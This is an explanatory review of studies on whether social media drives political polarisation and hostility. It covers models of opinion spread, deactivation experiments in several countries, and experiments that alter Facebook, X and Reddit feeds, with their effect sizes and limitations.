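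Bursztyn and colleagues use a simple model to show how a platform could produce converts. In each period, a person's opinion is a mixture of their previous opinion and those of the people they talk to, plus a random nudge from whatever else happens to them. Offline they talk to a cross-section of their city, which pulls them back towards the local average. Online they spend some of their time with people who already agree with them, which doesn't pull them anywhere. Let ω be the weight they give to their own previous opinion, τ the share of their conversations that take place on social media, h the share of those that are with like-minded people, and s² the variance of the nudges. Opinions in the city then settle into a bell curve with the variance

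s² / (1 − (ω + (1 − ω)τh)²)

More social media (a higher τ) spreads opinions out without changing the city's average. For example, if ω is 0.8, h is 0.5 and s is 1, moving 40% of conversations online raises the share of people more than two points above the average from 11.5% to 13.9%. The tolerant extreme grows by the same amount.

To test this, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. Because people may not admit to prejudice, the survey used a list experiment. Half of the respondents saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with a list that also included "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the extra statement. That share was about 38%, compared with 33% who admitted it when asked directly.

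According to the main estimate, 10% more VK users raised the hidden share by 9.5 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe, because it implies that a city with 50% more users than another would have nearly 39 points more xenophobes, which is more than the whole national figure. The 95% interval also runs from slightly below zero to about 20 points. Some increase is plausible, especially given the lone attackers, but this survey can't establish how big it was.

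The share who openly admitted their dislike did not rise with VK use, and may have fallen, whereas Williams's idea of normalisation predicts a rise. The researchers explain that VK also produced more people at the tolerant extreme, so xenophobes expected stronger disapproval. Normalisation may still have happened in countries where politicians with large followings openly expressed such dislike, but connecting people does not automatically cause it.

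### Posts, attacks and mobile internet

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted day-to-day changes in crimes against refugees in Germany. In the United States, hate crimes against Muslims rose in counties with many Twitter users, but only after Trump began campaigning for president, and mainly where nationalist groups already existed. The American result is similar to the Russian one, except that it depended on one politician's posts as well as on local attitudes.

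Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the German result could reflect a change only in when attacks happened. If a post on Tuesday morning leads someone to attack a refugee that day instead of on Friday, the daily figures will show an effect even though the year's total is the same. The American result isn't open to quite the same objection, but Trump's posts may have prompted people who already hated Muslims to act, without creating new hatred. The posts would still be a cause of the attacks, and the distinction would make no difference to the victims.

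Müller and Schwarz also worked with Rafael Jiménez Durán to study a German law that requires large platforms to remove hateful posts. They found that the law made posts less toxic and reduced hate crimes. This result is harder to explain by timing, and it suggests that removing hateful posts prevents at least some of the harm.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the worldwide spread of 3G, the mobile networks that made it practical to use the internet on a phone. They compared places with different amounts of 3G coverage, assuming that those with more weren't already turning against their governments for other reasons. In Bursztyn and colleagues' summary, 3G reduced support for governments and increased the vote for populists on both the left and the right. It also gave people a more accurate idea of corruption, so perceived corruption rose in corrupt countries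 and fell in countries that had little.

In this case, the technology revealed something true, and people's politics changed at least partly as a result. Gurri makes a similar argument about elites losing their monopoly on information. But the study measured access to the whole internet, including news sites and messaging, so it can't show how much of the change came from social media.

### Neighbours and followed accounts

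The VK model depends on people having more like-minded company online than offline. Among American Twitter users, the opposite seems to be true. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 Twitter accounts to voter registration records. For each user, they calculated the share of the thousand nearest voters who belonged to the user's party and the share of followed accounts that leaned the same way. The medians were 71% of neighbours and 66% of followed accounts for Democrats, and 57% and 51% for Republicans.

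The two measures aren't quite equivalent. Brown and colleagues assigned independent neighbours a probability of leaning towards each party, but treated accounts near the political centre as belonging to neither, which may make the online networks look more mixed. People also see some of the accounts they follow more than others. A gap of five or six points is therefore weak evidence of a difference, but there is no sign that the typical user moved from a mixed neighbourhood into a sealed echo chamber. Gentzkow and Shapiro found something similar for online news in 2011. Someone who read only foxnews.com or only nytimes.com would have had a more partisan news diet than 95% of Americans.

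Republicans over 60 were the main exception, with more like-minded company on Twitter than at home. This complicates the comparison of age groups, because older people who go online may have a different experience there from the young. But it can't explain much of the national trend if so few of the oldest Americans used social media.

The VK model assumes that contact with opponents makes people more moderate. If it applied to the United States, Twitter should have had that effect on its users, since it brought them into contact with more opponents than they had as neighbours. But Falkenberg and colleagues note that exchanges between opponents on social media are often toxic attacks. Someone who meets the other side mainly in that way might well like it less. The findings on segregation therefore count against the theory that social media polarises people by isolating them, but not against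 Haidt's complaint that it makes them too easy to attack.

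## Experiments that take people off social media

Researchers can measure the effects of leaving a platform by recruiting users who would leave for a certain sum, paying a randomly chosen group of them to do so, and later asking everyone the same questions. The random choice makes the groups comparable, but the method measures only how leaving affects the individual.

The largest experiment of this kind took place before the 2020 American presidential election. Meta put invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and asked those who clicked whether they would deactivate their accounts for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 willing people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 27% of them to six weeks and the rest to one. Because the comparison group also took a short break, both groups joined the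 study in much the same way, so one group was less likely to drop out more or try harder to please the researchers. A parallel experiment included 15,585 Instagram users.

Before the experiment, about 90% of participants used their platform on a given day. During the five weeks when only one group was supposed to stay off, 15–20% of that group still logged in on a given day. The researchers therefore scaled up the differences they found to estimate the effect of not using the platform at all. For example, if the two groups differed by 0.025 standard deviations and the experiment had cut use by 83%, they would estimate that effect at 0.030 standard deviations.

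Meta paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. But the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

### Two American elections

Some of the same researchers had already tried this on a smaller scale. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and concluded that this made them less polarised. Gentzkow told Haidt that Meta had left out this experiment. Of the 2,897 people in it, those who left Facebook ended up closer to the other party on policy, by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Facebook drove people apart on issues than that it made them dislike each other, and dislike is closer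 to what Haidt is worried about.

The effect on issues did not reappear in 2020. The results for both Facebook and Instagram ruled out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 among people who left Facebook, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062, and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

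Allcott and colleagues describe these effects as close to zero and small beside the long-term trend. They cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, a reduction of 0.031 would undo about a year and a half of growth in five weeks, which is quite a lot, but the figure may be noise.

The researchers suggest that the results on issues differed because they asked about different issues in 2020 and because people hear about politics from many sources during a presidential election. Participants who stayed on Facebook reported getting political information about 26 times a week from sources such as television, radio, friends and other websites. People who left Facebook reported getting it only about once a week less, and they spent around ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social media apps.

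An average effect of zero on polarisation can also hide a change of opinion. Leaving Facebook widened the gap on issues among strong Democrats and, less certainly, narrowed it among strong Republicans. Both groups may have moved towards the Democratic position, in which case Facebook had been moving people to the right rather than polarising them. The effect on votes fits this reading, since leaving Facebook reduced Trump's net vote by as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Biden. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Participants' opinions of Trump also barely changed, which would be surprising if the effect on votes were real.

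### Facts, rumours and mood

Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on what people knew. In 2020, those who left were 0.098 standard deviations worse at telling real news events from invented ones, but they were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. Williams attributes Republican doubts about Biden's victory to a campaign by party leaders. The experiment suggests that Facebook helped such a campaign reach people, or at least kept the fraud story in their minds.

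The evidence is limited, however. People's ability to reject misinformation improved by 0.042 standard deviations overall, which was not statistically significant. Confidence in the election didn't change on average, although Facebook use seemed to reduce it among the heaviest users. Participants also got their accounts back the day after the vote, before most of the "Stop the Steal" campaign.

Leaving Facebook or Instagram made people feel slightly better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Because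 the experiments were large enough to detect changes this small, they would very probably have detected a substantial fall in hostility.

Experiments that only ask people to cut down are harder to interpret. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four of them, with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some participants to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day and found no improvement in their mental health. But the vast majority went over the limit, so the result is mainly evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down.

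### Bosnia, where leaving made things worse

For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for the week around the July 2019 commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, by 0.24 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.45, so the effect could be trivial or substantial. The researchers had expected leaving to improve people's regard for other groups, since they would miss a week of bitter argument about the war.

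Asimovic and colleagues then compared participants by where they lived. Leaving Facebook had no effect in ethnically mixed towns and a clearly negative effect in towns where most people belonged to one group. People who left reported spending more time with friends and family. In the less mixed towns, they presumably spent the week hearing about the war only from their own side, whereas on Facebook they might have come across people grieving in a neighbouring town or a friend of a friend from another group.

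The content of Facebook doesn't explain the result. The researchers read what the most popular Bosnian news pages had posted that week and found that most articles emphasised the divisions between groups, so someone who had studied only those posts would have predicted the opposite result.

Facebook apparently improved people's attitudes toward other ethnic groups, but only where their offline surroundings were worse. Neither simple account fits this result, because leaving Facebook would not have changed these attitudes if it only revealed ethnic hostility, and should have made people more tolerant if it produced the hostility. The model of VK in Russia rests on the assumption that people meet a cross-section of society offline and like-minded people online. The reverse may be true in a segregated Bosnian town, so the same kind of technology could have the opposite effect there.

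However, only 353 people finished the study, and more people dropped out after learning that they had to leave Facebook than after learning that they could stay. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison between towns. They also can't tell whether the people who left became more hostile or those who stayed became less so.

Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the Bosnian experiment in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided, and found no overall effect on ethnic attitudes. The link with people's offline networks reappeared only among those who took part in 2021. The Bosnian result therefore makes it plausible that leaving a platform can make people more hostile, but doesn't show that it usually does so in divided societies.

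### France, Argentina and WhatsApp

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) measured political and ethnic hostility in the same people during France's 2022 presidential election. The researchers recruited 2,246 Facebook users and offered a random half €80 to stay off the site for about three weeks, until the day after the second round. They asked how warmly people felt towards their own and opposing parties, towards the left and the right, and towards French citizens with and without a North African or sub-Saharan background. Leaving Facebook had practically no effect on any of these feelings.

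But many participants may not have left Facebook. The polling company checked accounts and sent reminders, yet only a little over a third of those assigned to stay off said they hadn't looked at their feed at all. Arceneaux and colleagues compared the groups as assigned, without scaling up the result, so continued use would make any effect look smaller. Their study was also designed to detect effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. It counts against a large effect, but it couldn't have detected one as small as the American estimate of 0.03.

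Leaving social media has affected knowledge and mood more consistently across countries than hostility. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Time off Facebook | Hostility to the other side | News knowledge | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allcott and colleagues, United States, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | −0.06, not significant | −0.19 | Higher |
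| Asimovic and colleagues, Bosnia, 2019 | 353 | 1 week | +0.24 | −0.27 | +0.18, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues, United States, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | −0.03, not significant | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Arceneaux and colleagues, France, 2022 | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | About 0 | −0.07 | +0.05 |

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with earlier ones and found an average effect on polarisation of about zero. That average is not very informative, because it combines American feelings about parties with Bosnian feelings about ethnic groups, and the two moved in opposite directions.

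Leaving social media also backfired in Argentina. In *Does Social Media Cause Polarization?*, Di Tella, Gálvez and Schargrodsky studied how people reacted to a 2019 presidential debate. They had some Twitter users stop using the site and showed others material that contradicted their views. Both treatments increased polarisation among people who started in an echo chamber, unless they also missed the debate. People outside echo chambers became no more polarised, and perhaps less. The debate itself seems to have polarised people, and being on Twitter with their allies may somehow have softened its effect. As in Bosnia, the effect of leaving depended on what else was happening and who people associated with.

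WhatsApp is a useful comparison because it has no ranked feed, so any harm would have to come from the messages that friends and groups send. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports coordinated experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks before an election, researchers paid participants either to avoid photos, videos and other multimedia on WhatsApp or to use it for no more than ten minutes a day. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, and also less political news. Their well-being improved, but their political attitudes didn't change.

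An earlier experiment in Brazil, before the 2022 election, had a similar result. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that people who avoided multimedia on WhatsApp remembered fewer of the false rumours circulating at the time. They were no better at judging which claims were true, and no less polarised. Both experiments changed what people saw, with no detectable change in their political views.

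### What a small effect rules out

Williams would predict that leaving has small effects, and small effects make one version of the causal account hard to defend. Suppose Facebook has made its users 0.3 standard deviations more hostile, and that this hostility fades by half in five weeks if nothing renews it. People who left for five weeks would then have become 0.15 standard deviations less hostile. The 2020 experiment rules that out, since the largest reduction in its 95% interval was 0.062. Daily provocation on Facebook was therefore probably not keeping Americans much angrier than they would otherwise have been, at least among those who agreed to leave.

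Now suppose the same 0.3 fades by only 10% a year. Five weeks away would reduce it by 0.003, which no experiment of this size could detect. A lasting effect of earlier use would therefore produce the same result as no effect. This may be why hostility hardly changed while knowledge of the latest news fell.

A longer break would help to separate these possibilities, and the 2020 experiment partly provides one. People who had left Facebook still used it 23% less on average in the weeks after the payments ended, and a survey in December again found no significant effect on affective polarisation. But this covers only three months, the last part of it at reduced use, and most participants had already spent years on Facebook.

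Farrell's theory, which is about people's impressions of each other, also gets little support from the 2020 results. Allcott and colleagues measured how polarised people thought politics was, and leaving Facebook had no detectable effect on it. But people's impressions of others, like their dislike of them, could persist after they leave Facebook.

### A trial in 23 countries

A much broader experiment is under way. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in all. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being. *Nature* accepted the plan before the main data collection, which was due to run throughout 2026, so a finding of no effect should be as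 likely to be published as a large one. By early December 2026 the team had not published any results, including those of its pilot experiments, which had 894 participants in three countries. It withheld the pilot results because it wants academics and the public to predict the outcome first.

The trial should show whether Bosnia was an exception. The team will test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy, which the American experiments could not do. The trial will be less informative about any single country, because 8,000 people divided among 23 countries is about 350 each, roughly the number who finished the Bosnian study. Two weeks is also too short to show much about slow changes. But if people's attitudes towards other groups do change in that time, it will be hard to argue that social media only reveals those attitudes.

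## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Experiments in which people quit Facebook can't show which part of the platform made a difference, because people who leave lose family photographs and local news as well as the posts the algorithm chose. Other researchers have kept people on the platform and changed the posts they see. If a feed makes its users hostile by choosing hostile posts, showing them different posts should make them less hostile, but the change should hardly matter if the feed only shows people what they would have believed anyway.

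### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The collaboration between Meta and academics that produced the 2020 deactivation study also altered people's feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 1.3% of them agreed to take part. The volunteers were heavy users, and those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The main experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

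In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some volunteers from an algorithmic to a chronological feed. Those volunteers spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and they saw more political content. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The chronological feed therefore reduced one thing that might polarise people and increased another. Switching feeds made no detectable difference to issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

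Another experiment hid all reshared posts from some users' feeds, which comes closest to testing Haidt's complaint about easy sharing. These users saw less political news, and Cunningham notes that they also knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. But everyone else could still reshare attacks on them, so they had as much reason as before to keep quiet.

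Nyhan and colleagues tested the theory that people become extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. For half of 23,377 Facebook users, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Those sources then accounted for 36.2% of these users' views, compared with 53.7% for the other half. On a typical day, these users saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. Posts from the other side filled less than half of the gap, and most of the rest came from sources without a clear leaning. Eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, showed no detectable change.

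The people who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that a feed may reflect who its users already are more than it shapes their opinions. The clicking supports part of this revelation account, because people preferred their own side's posts even when the feed offered fewer of them. It doesn't show where they got that preference, which years on Facebook may have strengthened.

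In July 2026 the collaboration published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that cut users' exposure to content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%, again with no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls it good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But he points out that it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A change that small would be unlikely to transform the average person's politics. The experiment also counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice.

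But exposure was very uneven. For the 2.5% of Facebook users who saw the most of this material, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. The researchers found no effect among heavy consumers either, though their estimates for this group were less precise. Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, so it couldn't repeat this intervention there today.

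The collaboration also removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and reports no detectable effect on knowledge or polarisation. Most presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, who needed little persuading.

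### Meta's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta changed its algorithm during the experiments. They count 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, which Meta meant to slow the spread of viral posts and reduce false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data on links that Facebook users had viewed, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The algorithmic feed in Guess and colleagues' comparison therefore showed less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the time.

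This matters most for the finding that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. If the emergency measures cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), and the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%. This correction is probably too large, because the measures seem to have covered only about half of the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing is uncertain because the public still doesn't know when Meta introduced most of the changes.

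The researchers published a reply, and they had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta set the agenda.

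The criticism weakens the findings on attitudes less, because content from untrustworthy sources made up only about 3% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm polarises people by showing them false and inflammatory posts, Meta had temporarily removed some of those posts from the comparison group's feeds, which would make the effect harder to detect. But removing a quarter of 3% is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The more serious problem is that the experiments took place during an election emergency, and Meta may have run Facebook quite differently at other times.

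### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment with chronological feeds tested only what happens when the algorithm is turned off. An experiment on X could also test what happens when it is turned on, because X let users choose their feed. In 2023 the options were "For you", an algorithmic feed that included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and "Following", which was then chronological. About a quarter of the people in the experiment had chosen "Following".

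Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without help from X. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers had asked which feed each person was using beforehand, so the study amounted to two experiments. One turned the algorithm on for people who had been using the feed without it, and the other turned it off for people who were used to it.

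The figures below are the simple averages for the four groups.

| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Policy priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the criminal investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
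| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three measures, by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events also rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected affective polarisation or the party people identified with.

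Three of the four groups in the table had similar views after seven weeks. People new to the algorithm had much the same views as people who had used it all along, and only those who stayed off it throughout differed. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's views within weeks and the change lasts. But the researchers didn't choose which feed people used before the study, so chance and differences between the two kinds of user could also have produced some of the similarity.

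### Why turning it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this result. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organisations. People who had just switched to the algorithm began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Those accounts would still appear in their feeds after they turned the algorithm off.

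To check this, the researchers looked at what participants would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study, whichever feed they had used. The chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had stayed off it. There had been no such difference before the study. The algorithm had therefore changed the chronological feed, which people think of as their own choice, so that feed is a poor baseline for measuring the algorithm's effects.

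This would explain the hysteresis Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw in the experiment, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people's opinions changed. Only 556 of the people behind the switch-on result let the researchers see whom they followed, and fewer recorded their feeds. The order of events is also unclear. Someone whose views have moved to the right will probably follow more conservatives, so following them may be a result of the change in opinion rather than the reason it lasts.

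The switch-on result rests on about 1,200 people, a quarter of the sample. The effect could be between 0.7 and 8.7 points for policy priorities and between 1.8 and 13.0 for Zelensky, so its direction is much better established than its size. A small sample is a less likely explanation for the lack of a detected effect from switching off, because that comparison had three times as many people and would very probably have detected a reversal as large as the original change.

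People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to the algorithm. They were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish to be in control. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises this possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If differences between the groups are the whole explanation, the algorithm might never have had much effect on the majority who use it by default.

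The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that the study can't show what happens to someone who is new to X, since everyone in it was already an active user. In the same collection of comments, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever gets a strong response, which in this case happened to be conservative, and that in another country it might favour the left. This seems plausible, and it means that the result isn't evidence of a political motive at X, though the effect on users is still real.

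The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure. If the pattern is real, Williams would be right to say about this experiment that the feed persuaded people who were already inclined to agree, and Haidt would be right to say that they would not have reached these opinions, or not so soon, without it.

### Changing the feed from inside the browser

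Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered. To test a feed that no company provides, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages on the user's computer. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores each post and returns them in a new order. Volunteers in the comparison group install the same extension and have the same short delay, but their posts stay in the original order.

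This method avoids the problem that arose with Meta, because researchers control what they change and don't need the company's agreement. But *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a workaround for having no access to the platform itself. An extension changes only what one user sees, and usually only on a desktop computer, although people mostly use social media on their phones. Researchers also don't know what the company may be changing in the underlying feed. The paper recommends open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own working feeds.

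Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. They first reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and the final version appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight things, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a tenth of the posts participants saw met this definition.

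The study took place in July and August 2024 and lasted ten days for each of its 1,256 participants. For the first three days, the researchers only took baseline measurements. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. They couldn't search X for extra posts, so they took them from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that agreed with the user's politics. Each group had its own comparison group.

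The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their comparison group did, and people who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The 95% intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from 0.17 to 4.79, so either effect could be very small. But the effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and surveys inside the feed had similar results. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were trying to give the answers the researchers wanted.

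Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree effect to about three years of the national trend, but that trend has lasted for decades, and nobody knows whether the participants still felt the same a month later. People also reported less anger and sadness while they were using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the researchers found no difference in emotions when they asked again after the study.

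The experiment shows that hostile posts make people dislike the other side more. It doesn't show that X's algorithm has this effect, because the comparison was with X as it is, not with X without ranking. A chronological feed might contain just as many hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that ranks by engagement may promote politics. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones.

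### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A larger study tested whether such effects last for months and appear on other platforms. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for better ways to rank posts. They tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election and an inauguration. For each participant, a browser extension either applied one of the five rankings to all three platforms or left the feeds unchanged.

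One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as posts in which liberals took a typically conservative position. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. The last added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

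Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people warmed towards the other side and partly because they cooled towards their own. Only two of the rankings had statistically significant effects individually. The one that also moved down insults and outrage reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044.

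This result is close to the limit of what the study could detect. Stray and colleagues had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and one out of ten can easily cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck. All five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, which is reassuring, but less so than five separate experiments would be, because the researchers compared each ranking with the same 2,729 people. If those people happened to become more polarised for some other reason, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation. The number of people answering the surveys also fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 before the inauguration, though those who left didn't differ noticeably from those who stayed.

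Most other outcomes stayed the same, including well-being, knowledge of the news, and support for political violence. Changing the feed also had no detectable effect on how much support for violence people thought there was, which is the kind of belief about other people that Farrell thinks social media distorts.

Williams argues that platforms mostly give people what they want. When researchers changed the ranking, participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, which fits that argument, but slightly more on X, by 0.32 minutes a day. If a less hostile feed holds people's attention at least as well, it's hard to argue that X's ordinary feed is so hostile because users want hostility. Time isn't the same as enjoyment, though, and participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who saw added news or posts that defied stereotypes.

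### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each group of researchers changed and what happened to people's attitudes and knowledge.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | For how long | What moved | What did not detectably move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed instead of algorithmic | 3 months | None of the main attitudes | Polarisation, political knowledge |
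| Reshares experiment, Facebook | No reshared posts | 3 months | News knowledge, −0.07 standard deviations | Polarisation, trust in institutions |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None of the main attitudes | Polarisation, belief in false claims |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | 70% less from untrustworthy sources | 3 months | None of the main attitudes | Polarisation, belief in false claims |
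| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events, 0.12 standard deviations to the right | Affective polarisation, party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None | All of the above |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party, +2.1 or −2.5 degrees | Emotions after the study |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties, −1.5 degrees | News knowledge, well-being, support for violence |

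Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as an effect. The alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The Meta experiments on chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources had a margin of error of about 0.03, so they would probably have missed a reduction of that size. Cunningham complains that the abstracts of the three Meta papers didn't include the size of the effects ruled out, so readers took "no measurable effect" to mean none at all. Both sets of results are compatible with an effect on affective polarisation of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, although the Meta results are equally compatible with zero.

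The researchers also removed very different amounts of hostility. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook cut uncivil posts only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. Participants in the X study saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, and the researchers removed roughly nine in ten of the hostile posts, or about 15 a day. The studies defined "uncivil" and "hostile" differently, but the gap is large enough to matter. It suggests that people's feelings about the other side depend more on the tone of political posts than on whether the posts come from their own side.

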